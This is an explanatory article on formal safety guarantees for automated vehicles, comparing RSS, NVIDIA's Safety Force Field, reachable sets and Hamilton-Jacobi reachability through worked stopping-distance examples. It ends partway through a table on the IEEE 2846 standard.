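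No car drives perfectly straight, so RSS also uses the margin μ to ignore small sideways movements. It counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its original line before straying μ/2 from it. Without this rule, every small steering correction would count as a movement towards a neighbour.

Two vehicles can collide only if they are too close both along and across the lane, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When one car follows another, they are already too close across the lane, so the danger begins when the gap along the lane becomes too short, and the rear car has to brake. When two cars drive side by side, the danger begins when they drift too close together, and they have to stop drifting.

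This also determines who must act in a cut-in, which the single-lane proof doesn't cover. If the van pulls across 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle when the safe gap is 23 m, the lateral distance becomes unsafe last, so the van has to straighten out. If it keeps moving across, the ego vehicle must still try to avoid the crash.

Lane coordinates stop working where roads meet. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a main road and another car approaches on a side road at 10 m/s. In the main road's coordinates, all of that car's speed is lateral. With the limits above, the safe lateral distance would be 69 m, so the ego vehicle would have to treat any such car closer than that as if it were about to enter the lane, even if its driver was slowing for a stop sign.

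### Crossing paths as arrival and exit times

Two road users on crossing routes can collide only if both are in the conflict zone, the area that both routes cover, at the same time. The model's only variables are therefore each road user's speed and distance from the zone. The width of the zone and the lengths of the vehicles are constants.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and approaches a cycle crossing at 10 m/s. The zone begins 30 m ahead and is 1.5 m wide along the ego vehicle's route. At constant speed, the ego vehicle enters after 3.0 s, and its rear bumper leaves after (30 + 1.5 + 4.5)/10 = 3.6 s. A cyclist on a bicycle 1.8 m long is 12 m from the zone and rides at 5 m/s. The zone is 2 m wide in her direction, so she enters after 2.4 s and leaves after 3.16 s. The two periods overlap by 0.16 s, so the ego vehicle will hit the bicycle's rear wheel if neither changes speed.

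If the cyclist can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², she may arrive at the zone at any time between 2.0 and 4.0 s. If she brakes at the limit from the start, she stops half a metre inside the zone, so she may never leave it. The ego vehicle can't clear the zone within two seconds without speeding up drastically, so it must be able to stop before the zone. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it needs 13.3 m to stop. It can therefore drive on for another 1.7 s, and by then it will have seen whether she sped up or slowed down.

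Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept two vehicles on crossing routes as safely apart if any of the following is true:

- The vehicle without priority can still stop before it reaches the other's route.
- One vehicle is ahead of the other, and the one behind can stop in time even if the one ahead brakes as hard as the limits allow.
- For every point that both could pass, their possible arrival times don't overlap.

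Under the first condition, a driver on the main road doesn't have to slow down for a car on the side road that can still stop at the junction. But a driver with priority must not insist on it. For example, a driver who gets a green light must brake for a car trapped by traffic in the middle of the junction if she has room to do so.

When the ego vehicle can't tell whether another car will go straight or turn, RSS requires it to check every possible route and respond to each.

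### Everywhere a road user could be

A reachable set can describe another road user's options without assuming a particular route. The simplest version treats the road user as a point with a maximum speed or acceleration. For example, a point that can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction is within a circle of radius 2·t metres around its starting position after t seconds.

For cars, Althoff and co-authors developed a method with two sets, which Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, restate and extend. The first set follows from tyre grip, which limits the total acceleration to some value a whether the driver brakes, speeds up or steers. After t seconds, the car lies inside a circle. The circle's centre is the point the car would have reached at its present speed and direction, and its radius is

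½·a·t²

With a = 10 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s will be within 5 m of its predicted position after one second and within 20 m after two. The two-second circle is therefore 40 m across, which would cover both pavements and perhaps the houses behind them. It would also include the car's current position, although a car braking at 10 m/s² would stop 5 m ahead of that point. The method therefore assumes that nobody drives backwards.

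The second set contains the stretch of lane that the car can reach if it follows the road. It caps the car's speed at a realistic value that allows for some speeding, such as 110% of the speed limit. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the same car will be between 5 and 29 m further along its lane after two seconds. If each set contains every position the car may reach, their overlap does too, so the ego vehicle only has to avoid the overlap, enlarged by the other car's dimensions.

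The ego vehicle compares its planned path with these sets over consecutive short time intervals. Checking only at separate moments could miss a collision that happens between those moments, since a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in a tenth of a second.

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) works through a case with a no-passing sign. Its model of another car has four state variables, two for position and two for speed, and allows an acceleration of up to 9 m/s² along the road and up to 9 m/s² across it. The car drives at about 30 m/s, and the sensors measure each position and speed to within 0.1. After one second, the car could be anywhere in an area about 9.4 m long and 9.4 m wide. It has passed the sign by then, so if it obeys the sign and stays on the road, it must be in its own 4 m wide lane.

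Kochdumper and Bak remove the forbidden areas from the prediction, along with places that are still legal but from which the predicted car could no longer return to its lane before the sign. This leaves the ego vehicle more room to plan in, but the guarantee then covers only drivers who obey the sign.

### Comparing the space each party needs to stop

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated vehicles, uses a method called the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a "safety procedure" for each road user. For a car, this means braking at a rate between a set minimum and maximum while driving straight on or following the lane. The car's "claimed set" is all the space it could occupy at each moment until it stops, given any braking rate in that range.

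The method's one rule is that both road users must start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. A car carrying out its safety procedure claims no new space, so two sets that don't overlap when both parties start to brake will never overlap. Each car lies inside its claimed set, so the cars can't collide.

If two cars drive toward each other at 14 m/s each and brake at 4 m/s², each needs 24.5 m to stop, so both must start braking by the time they are 49 m apart. RSS requires 70.8 m in the same situation because it allows for both cars accelerating during a half-second response time. Nistér and colleagues leave response time out of the rule and expect each manufacturer to add enough margin for its own system's delay.

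To decide whether an action is at least as good as braking, the vehicle calculates how the action would change the overlap. In a line of traffic, the car in front may continue because braking would only increase the overlap. In a close cut-in, the car changing lanes has to steer back, but it doesn't have to brake, because speeding up also reduces the overlap. The driver behind it may brake and steer away. RSS has separate rules for most of these cases, while the Safety Force Field handles them with one calculation.

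Nistér and colleagues also argue that a method with separate lateral and longitudinal distances, such as RSS, can't allow a car to push its way into a slow, congested lane. The merging car has to put its nose into the lane before the driver behind leaves a gap, and at that moment neither distance is safe. But a car braking at 4 m/s² from 2 m/s stops within half a metre, so the claimed sets are hardly bigger than the cars and needn't overlap. The argument is geometrical and comes from a competitor of Mobileye, but treating the two distances separately does have this drawback.

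The Safety Force Field leaves out right of way. If a cyclist fails to give way, the car must still brake for her. Separate software handles traffic rules, so a misread sign can't switch off collision avoidance. However, a car can satisfy the Safety Force Field and still drive badly, for example by stopping in the middle of a junction.

### A pedestrian three metres from the car's path

A pedestrian can start, stop and turn almost at once. For example, a person who stands 3 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path and can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction could reach the path in 1.5 s. The ego vehicle in this example is 4.5 m long, drives at 8 m/s (29 km/h), responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

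The car can avoid her in two ways. It can stop before it reaches her, which takes 9.3 m (4 m to respond and 5.3 m to brake). Or it can pass before she gets there. It travels 12 m in 1.5 s, but its rear bumper has to clear her too, so its front must be no more than 7.5 m away. If its front is between 7.5 and 9.3 m away, it can't safely do either.

The table gives these distances for other speeds, and for a person who stands 5 m from the path and needs 2.5 s to reach it.

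| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Can pass first from within (person 3 m away) | Can pass first from within (person 5 m away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 3.3 m | 1.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 6 m/s | 6.0 m | 4.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 9.3 m | 7.5 m | 15.5 m |
| 14 m/s | 23.3 m | 16.5 m | 30.5 m |

With the person 3 m away, the stopping distance is always the larger figure. Subtracting the two gives the length of the unsafe band:

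1.5 m + (v − 6)²/12

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s. The band is shortest at 6 m/s, where it is still 1.5 m long, because a faster car needs more room to stop and a slower one takes longer to get past. Accelerating doesn't eliminate the band either. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s, it can pass first from up to 8.5 m away, but it needs 9.3 m to stop.

An approaching car can't get from "able to stop" to "able to pass first" without crossing the band of distances where it can do neither. To stay safe in the strong sense, it has to stop and wait until the person moves away. With 5 m of clearance, the band vanishes for speeds between about 2.5 and 21.5 m/s, because the car can pass first from distances at which it could still stop. Below about 3.45 m of clearance, the band exists at every speed. On many streets, people walk within a metre or two of the traffic, so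 a car with this model could hardly drive there.

A worst-case model of pedestrians needs more than a speed limit to be usable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume that a pedestrian will stop. In their model, she may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, and then she brakes at 2 m/s². If she is standing still, she moves at most 25 cm while responding and another 25 cm while braking, so a car needs to stay only half a metre away. If she is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s, the same calculation gives 2.4 m, so a car could still pass her at a distance of 3 m. For a person running at 10 km/h, they state a distance of roughly 15 m, but their parameters give only about 5 m.

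RSS adds assumptions about who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield. On a road with a pavement, or at a crossing where pedestrians have a red light, the car may assume a pedestrian will stay where she is. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

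Nistér and colleagues allow an inattentive pedestrian's safety procedure to be running in any direction as fast as she can. This assumption creates the unsafe band, and they acknowledge that it makes the vehicle drive conservatively. They also describe an additional check for cautious driving, which doesn't rely on pedestrians noticing the car before they are in its path.

The two approaches differ most when a child might run after a ball. RSS assumes that she won't, so it lets the car drive past at normal speed. If she does, the car can hit her without having broken any rule, so in this case RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame.

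### Road users that the ego vehicle can't see

A parked lorry or the corner of a building may hide a road user whose position and speed the ego vehicle can't measure. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore place an imaginary vehicle at the edge of the visible area. It may be anywhere along that edge, with any speed and heading within set limits. The ego vehicle computes one reachable set for all these possibilities and avoids it as it would a visible road user's.

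The method needs only one imaginary vehicle per edge, because a car further back in the same lane can't reach the ego vehicle's path any sooner under the same limits. It ignores edges where traffic drives out of view, lanes that never meet the ego vehicle's route and lanes without right of way. The limit of the sensors' range, which is 50 m from the ego vehicle in the simulations by Orzechowski and colleagues, also counts as an edge.

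Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a crossroads at 8 m/s and can see 20 m of the crossing street, where traffic has priority. The speed limit there is 50 km/h, and the model allows 10% more, or 15.3 m/s, so a hidden car could arrive in 1.3 s. The ego vehicle can clear a 3 m lane in that time only if it is already within 3 m of the lane. It needs 9.3 m to stop, so between 3 m and 9.3 m from the lane, again, neither stopping nor crossing is safe. To cross without slowing down, it would have to see about 32 m of the street. Otherwise it must slow down and move up to the corner to look.

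RSS also requires the ego vehicle to assume that there is a road user in every hidden place, but it excludes situations defined as unreasonable, such as a hidden car driving much too fast. Without this exclusion, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, nobody could ever pull out past a building, because a distant hidden car could always be going fast enough to crash into them.

They make the same kind of exception by letting the ego vehicle assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car won't jump out. If she stood 1 m from the vehicle's path and ran out at 2 m/s, she would reach it in half a second. In that time a car at 8 m/s travels 4 m and has only just begun to brake. Without the exception, the ego vehicle would have to crawl past every row of parked cars. Nistér and colleagues do assume hidden road users behind parked vehicles, but only where one could reasonably expect them and at reasonable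 speeds, which leaves much of the decision to whoever sets those limits.

A car ahead can hide things as well, as in the last section, where the leading car swerved at the last moment and revealed a stationary one. To be safe from this at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², the ego vehicle would have to stay 45 m behind every car, even before allowing for a response time, and drivers often keep less. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of her. This is true, and no collision occurs, if everyone follows the rules. If she breaks them and swerves, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it may be unclear who was responsible.

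### When shape and steering matter

Treating a vehicle as a point or a box aligned with the lane works well for most cars, but less well for a tractor with a semitrailer, which bends in the middle and can be five times as long as it is wide. When the tractor turns sharply, the trailer cuts the corner and may swing into the next lane while the tractor stays in its own.

Two-dimensional time-to-collision also accounts for sideways motion and the size of the vehicles. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry with a 13 m trailer. The car's front is 6 m behind the trailer's rear edge, gaining 5 m every second. The trailer is drifting towards the car's path, closing the 1 m sideways gap at 0.5 m/s. The car draws level with the trailer's rear edge after 1.2 s, when the sideways gap is still 0.4 m, so it doesn't hit the back. The gap closes after 2 s, when the car's front is 4 m past the rear edge, and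 the trailer hits the car's side. Ordinary time-to-collision predicts a rear-end crash after 1.2 s and, once the car has drawn level, no crash.

This calculation assumes that all the vehicles point the same way. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, drop that assumption by adding the headings of the car and of the lorry's tractor and trailer. They also work out how the trailer's heading will change as it follows the tractor. The time-to-collision is the shorter of the times for the tractor and the trailer.

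A driving-simulator test of the measure used 30 cut-ins by a tractor-semitrailer, of which 15 ended in a sideswipe and 15 in a rear-end collision. Both the new measure and the older two-dimensional one predicted a collision every time, but the new one identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes and the older one only 7. At 1.38 s before impact, a typical driver's response time, the predicted time of a sideswipe was off by 10% on average with the new measure and by 32% with the older one. For rear-end collisions, the older measure was slightly more accurate.

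All these scenarios were designed to end in a crash, so the test can't show how often the measure would raise a false alarm when a lorry changes lanes safely. RSS uses a simpler method, applying its distances to the worst-placed point of each vehicle, which also covers a car with an open door. For a lorry in a bend, the ego vehicle must still locate the end of the trailer.

Steering matters when the ego vehicle may swerve instead of braking. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes about one second at any speed, so the distance travelled during the swerve is proportional to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s, the swerve takes 30 m and a stop at 6 m/s² takes 75 m. At 8 m/s, the swerve takes 8 m and the stop 5.3 m.

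That estimate treats the car as a point that can slide sideways, as RSS does. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki) instead uses the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel midway between them. Its state variables are the car's position, speed and heading, and the driver controls the steering angle and acceleration. The car can move sideways only by turning, and its sideways acceleration at speed v on a curve of radius R, v²/R, must stay below a limit.

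A car that turns also takes up more width. If it is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide and rotates by 10 degrees about its middle, its corners lie up to 1.28 m from the line it was driving along, instead of 0.9 m. A swerve that clears an obstacle by 30 cm in the point model would therefore hit it. De Iaco and colleagues enclose the turning car in a larger rectangle to allow for this. They also compare their swerves with those of a more detailed model that includes tyre forces, and conclude that a bicycle model with limited sideways acceleration gives an accurate upper bound on the distance needed.

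They show that a car that can swerve may safely follow more closely than one that relies on the RSS braking response. Part of the advantage arises because they compare swerves with comfortable braking, and an emergency stop would be shorter. The result also assumes that a lane or hard shoulder beside the ego vehicle is free, and that drivers don't turn back after committing to a lane change. Nistér and colleagues are wary of relying on evasive manoeuvres because the space next to the car may not be free, and a swerve into it can endanger people who weren't involved in the original conflict.

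## How many variables can a worst-case safety calculation handle?

When cars can swerve as well as brake, whether they can avoid a collision depends on how each driver steers and brakes in response to the other, so stopping distances alone aren't enough to tell. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method from control theory that works for almost any equations of motion, finds every state from which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision if the other driver always does the worst thing possible. The computation required grows so fast with the number of state variables that a calculation with seven is already difficult.

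### A chase between two cars

The method treats an encounter as a pursuit game in which the other driver tries to hit the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle tries to get away. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the pursuer a small advantage by letting her respond instantly to whatever the evader does. A guarantee has to cover the other driver's worst response to any action by the ego vehicle. The tutorial doesn't assume that real drivers can respond instantly.

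The game's relative state x describes the encounter from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, for example by the other car's relative position and both cars' speeds. The function ℓ(x) gives the distance between the cars and is negative where they overlap. The collision set contains all states where ℓ(x) is zero or less.

The value function V(x, τ) is the smallest distance that will occur in the next τ seconds, starting from state x, if both players play perfectly. If V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision during that time. The states where V is zero or negative form the avoid set, in which the other driver can force a collision whatever the ego vehicle does.

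In car following, the margin h from Wang's motorway planner is the gap left once both cars have braked to a stop. V over a long horizon equals h if both cars can brake at b and the faster ego vehicle responds without delay.

With b = 6 m/s² and a gap of 20 m, V is 13.75 m when the ego vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and the car ahead at 5 m/s. When the ego vehicle is moving at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s, V is −2.9 m, so braking cannot prevent a collision if the car ahead brakes at its limit.

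Most encounters have no such formula, and a computer has to solve an equation for V instead. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write it as

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − ℓ} = 0, with V = ℓ at τ = 0

H = max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here f gives the rate at which each state variable changes when the ego vehicle takes action u and the other driver takes action d. ∇V lists how strongly V depends on each variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the cars move. H is this rate when the other driver chooses d to make V fall as fast as possible and the ego vehicle chooses u to counter this.

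The term ∂V/∂τ − H is the rate at which V changes as the game gets longer, minus the rate at which the players' best moves change V. Since V is the smallest distance over the whole game, it cannot exceed the present distance ℓ, so V − ℓ cannot be positive. The first term cannot be positive either, and at every state at least one of the two is zero.

The car-following value function passes this test. When both cars brake at b, the effects of the changing gap and speeds on V cancel, so H is zero and V stays constant. If the ego vehicle holds its speed of 30 m/s while the car ahead brakes at b, V falls by 30 m every second, which is the distance the RSS formula adds for each second of response time.

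Requiring the ego vehicle to avoid every position the other car could reach leaves out the ego vehicle's ability to react later. The game includes those reactions, so it usually permits more maneuvers. A computer can also solve the equation in advance and store V in a table, so the vehicle only has to look up values while driving.

### The price of another variable

The standard solvers store V at the points of a grid. The table shows the size of a grid with 50 points per variable.

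| Variables | Values to store | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 1.25 gigabytes |
| 7 | 781 billion | 3.1 terabytes |
| 9 | 1.95 quadrillion | 7.8 petabytes |

The solver also has to update every value at every time step, so computing time grows along with memory. Adding one more car adds four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), which multiplies the size of the grid by 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

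### Seven variables on a test track

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2019), Leung, Schmerling and colleagues extended the method to seven variables, which they believed nobody had done before for two vehicles. They wanted a model accurate enough for a real car that has to swerve. Their ego vehicle has six variables (two for position, plus heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and the human-driven car has only four (two for position, plus heading and speed), which makes ten in all.

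A collision depends only on the cars' relative position and heading, so three variables can describe these instead of six, which leaves seven variables in total. The two speeds can't be replaced by one relative speed, for the same reason that car following needs both.

Even so, using 50 points per variable was impractical. Leung and colleagues used 13 points for each of the two position variables and 9 for each of the others, which gives a grid of about 10 million points. Neighbouring points are 2.5 m apart along the ego vehicle's direction of travel and 22.5 degrees apart in heading, and the controller interpolates between them. The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of points, a grid with 50 per variable would take more than 600 years.

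They tested the table on X1, a full-size experimental car with electronic steering and brakes. X1 started beside a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, and the two cars had to swap lanes at about 8 m/s. In some trials the person deliberately swerved at X1.

One controller followed the planned path without using the table. Another switched to the strongest avoidance manoeuvre once V fell to 0.05 m. Leung and colleagues' design also became active at 0.05 m, but it kept as close to the planned path as it could while using only actions that would not lower V further, even if the other driver responded in the worst possible way. It was nearly as safe as the switching controller, judged by how far and for how long V was negative. It was also nearly as gentle as the controller without a table, whereas the switching controller braked hard and swerved far out of its lane.

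The researchers also simulated a controller that assumed the other car would keep its speed and heading. That controller crashed when the other car curved into its lane, while the researchers' own controller avoided the collision.

However, V fell below zero in every experiment, even with the two controllers meant to prevent it. In one trial it dropped from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second, so a perfect pursuer could have forced a 30 cm overlap. Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model of their own car. The calculation assumes that X1 can change its steering angle instantly, but the real steering takes about two seconds to move between its limits. X1's fallback manoeuvre was therefore weaker than the table assumed.

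The model errs in the opposite direction for the human-driven car. It makes the ego vehicle too cautious by letting that car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. X1 sometimes swerved away from a car that was only driving slightly off-centre in its own lane.

A larger safety buffer doesn't solve the problem. It would have to exceed 0.5 m to allow for the steering delay, but V is only about 0.5 m when the cars start side by side, so X1 could no longer swap lanes. Modelling the delay would take an eighth variable, and modelling it for the other car too would take a ninth.

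### Splitting the problem

If the equations of motion separate into parts, the computer can solve several small problems instead of one large one. With 50 grid points per variable, splitting six variables into two groups of three reduces the number of grid values from 15.6 billion to 250,000. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that gives exact results for some systems even when the parts share variables or controls. Their examples include models of quadrotor drones with six and ten variables.

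When an exact split is impossible, one can drop a variable and let the opponent choose a new value for it at every moment. The result still covers every real behaviour, along with many impossible ones. In car following, for example, dropping the front car's speed means assuming that this car could stop instantly at any time.

The most common way to split the calculation is to consider each neighbouring vehicle separately. The safety guarantee still holds when the ego vehicle only brakes, as in the RSS rule for car following, but swerving away from one car may lead it into another. Bansal and colleagues report a safety proof for three vehicles that combines the pairwise results with a further layer of decision logic. They also describe a scheme in which each drone treats those with higher priority as moving obstacles.

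Leung and colleagues likewise treated the other car and a wall beside the road separately. A joint calculation would have needed two more variables, for the distance and angle to the wall. With nine points for each, it would have taken nearly eight months instead of 70 hours.

### Narrowing the other driver's options

A driver in the middle of a left turn is unlikely to swerve right. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses this to shrink the avoid set. The paper derives six driving modes from predicted paths of cars at a T-junction and a roundabout. The modes are slowing, steady driving, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout, and each allows only a limited range of accelerations and turning rates. The paper computes one table for each mode and another for everything a car can physically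 do.

The model has only five variables because it leaves out the ego vehicle's sideways speed and turning rate. A five-variable table still takes hours to compute, so the ego vehicle can't update it during the drive. Instead, the vehicle predicts the other car's path, decides which mode fits and switches to the table for that mode.

In simulations at the junction and the roundabout, the cars came within a metre of each other 55 times without a safety controller, 4 times with the prediction-based tables and twice with the full worst-case table. In five of the six test cases, the ego vehicle's average deviation from its path was 15 to 37% smaller with the prediction-based tables than with the full table.

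In the sixth case, splitting by obstacle took the ego vehicle further from its planned path than using the full table did. The vehicle swerved to avoid an oncoming car and ended up near the kerb. A separate controller for kerbs then took over and drove it further along the kerb. Its largest deviation was 16.7 m, compared with 4 m with the full table.

Predictions also weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues calculate the probability that it holds by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability that this path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 95% and 90%, the guarantee has an 85.5% chance of holding, which is very low for a safety system. The simulations didn't test this weakness, because the other car always drove exactly as predicted.

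*Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (Shih, 2019) offers an alternative that uses several nested ranges of actions. In an experiment with eight people, the sets computed from these ranges contained between 75% and 100% of their paths. The 100% figure applies only to the paths in the experiment, but a planner could still choose how much risk to accept.

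### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can take a state as input and return V, so there is no grid to store, and the memory required no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables. A method called DeepReach trains such a network by picking random states and adjusting the network until the equation for V nearly holds at each of them.

DeepReach satisfies the equation only approximately and penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned V may be too high and the ego vehicle may treat an unsafe state as safe. Givens and colleagues changed the training so that errors tend towards caution. Their network can only subtract from the present distance ℓ, so V never exceeds ℓ. For the other part of the equation, they train the network to keep ∂V/∂τ − H below a small negative margin, −ε, instead of at zero.

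They prove that the exact solution of this stricter equation is never higher than the true V and at most ε·τ lower. With distances in metres, a margin of 0.1 m/s and a horizon of one second, the solution is too cautious by at most 10 cm. The margin also covers an error in the equations of motion, as long as the error changes H by no more than ε.

These proofs don't automatically apply to a trained network, which only approximates the exact solution. If ∂V/∂τ − H never exceeds some small number δ, one can restore the guarantee by treating every state with V up to δ times the horizon as unsafe. But this bound must hold at every state, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of samples can establish it only with some probability. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a bound on the network's error. If the learned V is never wrong by more than 10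 cm, the states where it is 10 cm or less include every unsafe state. Such a guarantee is as strong as one from an exact solution, provided the equations of motion are right.

Givens and colleagues tested their method on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 variables, the largest of which was a quadrotor. The method missed fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than DeepReach and a newer variant, but intervened only slightly more often.

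One can also learn the value function from driving data, without writing down equations of motion. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, did this for a car that is described by six variables and must avoid an obstacle that appears suddenly. Their system helps a human driver and takes more control as the car approaches the avoid set. They report that it prevented collisions on a real vehicle.

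The team used data augmentation to expand just over 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers into 31 million samples. The augmented samples don't add independent evidence of what a car can do at its limits. The game has only one player because the obstacles don't act against the car, so the result doesn't cover a hostile or careless second driver.

### Safety calculations on camera images

The methods so far need someone to choose the state variables. World models, the networks that predict what a camera will see next, can make this unnecessary. They compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predict how the latent changes with each action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute the value function from such latents. A classifier trained on labelled images replaces the distance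 ℓ, and V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of the average V(z′)}

Here z is the current latent, a is an action and z′ is a possible next latent. One of their latents has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning.

The check on this result used a simulated car simple enough to solve exactly. The car has three variables, drives at 1 m/s and must steer round a single obstacle. The image-based controller was started from 250 states in which the exact solution guarantees that a crash is avoidable. It avoided the obstacle from 240 of them and crashed from the other ten. A controller trained in the same way, but with access to the car's true state, succeeded from 246, so working from images reduced the success rate only slightly.

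The learned V also weakens the worst-case assumption. The equation includes no opponent that chooses the worst outcome, and when the world model predicts several possible futures, the equation averages over them. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 in 99% of predictions and to a collision with V = −1 in the rest. The average is 0.98, so the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could take the worst of several predictions instead, but this would still cover only futures that the world model can generate.

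They say that a perfect solution would, in theory, give an assurance only with respect to the training data. When they removed right turns from the data, the filter became too cautious, because the data no longer showed that the car could escape to the right. Missing examples of what other road users can do would probably make the filter not cautious enough, since it wouldn't guard against those actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, causing the filter to fail.

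A large number of inputs can also make these methods look more powerful than they are. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a safety filter for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 input values. It worked on tracks not used in training and on a physical car. But most of these values describe the view from the car, and the car's own motion depends on only a few variables, so the problem is much easier than one with 16,000 independent state variables.

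Compression can also discard information that safety depends on. If a latent doesn't record whether a pedestrian is standing or walking, the filter must make the same decision for both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. They group similar latents and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse these safe ones. In a simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe actions, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

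Mootz and colleagues also show how to get a statistical guarantee for any latent, even a poor one. The filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The threshold is based on the scores of a calibration set of unsafe actions not used in training. With 999 such actions and a permitted error rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe action then has at most a 1% chance of getting through, averaged over possible calibration sets.

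This holds only if future unsafe actions come from the same distribution as those used for calibration, which may not be true in a new city or with a new driving policy. A refusal also helps only if the fallback manoeuvre works. An error rate of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions, so a rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999.

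## How are the assumed limits on other road users' behaviour set?

Every worst-case guarantee described so far holds only while other road users stay within their assumed limits, and someone has to choose those limits. Looser limits cover more behaviour but make the ego vehicle keep larger gaps and wait longer.

### What a looser limit costs

The table uses the two cars at 14 m/s from the section on following distance. The ego vehicle may speed up at 2 m/s² for half a second before it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The table shows how the required gap depends on the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead, and how many 4.5 m cars could use a lane per hour if all kept exactly that gap. The last column gives the highest speed at which the ego vehicle could hit the car ahead if that car braked at 10 m/s².

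| Assumed limit for the car ahead | Gap at 14 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour at 14 m/s | Impact speed at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 19.0 m | 60.4 m | 2,140 | 26 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 23.1 m | 79.1 m | 1,820 | 16 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 25.6 m | 90.4 m | 1,680 | no impact |
| Stops instantly | 35.4 m | 135.4 m | 1,260 | no impact |

The front car's braking distance is its squared speed divided by twice the assumed braking limit, so each further increase in the limit adds less to the required gap. At 14 m/s, raising the limit from 6 to 8 m/s² adds 4.1 m, and raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² adds only 2.5 m. Good tyres on dry asphalt allow about 10 m/s², so a limit set there covers nearly all braking by the car ahead and still lets city traffic flow. On a motorway, the same limit requires a headway of three seconds, and other drivers will often move into a gap that long.

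Physical limits are much less useful for pedestrians. A review of published measurements, summarised by IEEE (2022), lists top speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging in laboratory studies, 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker at a junction, and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A pedestrian 3 m from the ego vehicle's path would reach it in 1.7 s at the walking speed, 0.65 s at the jaywalking speed and 0.24 s at the running speed. An ego vehicle that assumed pedestrians might move at the running speed could hardly drive past anyone on a pavement.

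Traffic law can narrow the range of assumed behaviour, as the speed limits and the no-passing sign did in earlier examples, but only for people who obey it.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846-2022 is a technical standard on assumptions about other road users. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published it in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The working group included carmakers, suppliers, mobility companies, universities and governments.

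The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the working group's overview of the draft defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview contrasts this with the theoretical worst case, such as a car ahead suddenly braking as hard as it can or a pedestrian jumping into the road without warning.

For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that a developer must bound. The table gives examples from the draft.

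| Situation | Quantities that need a limit |
|---|---|
| Another road user is ahead | Hardest braking |
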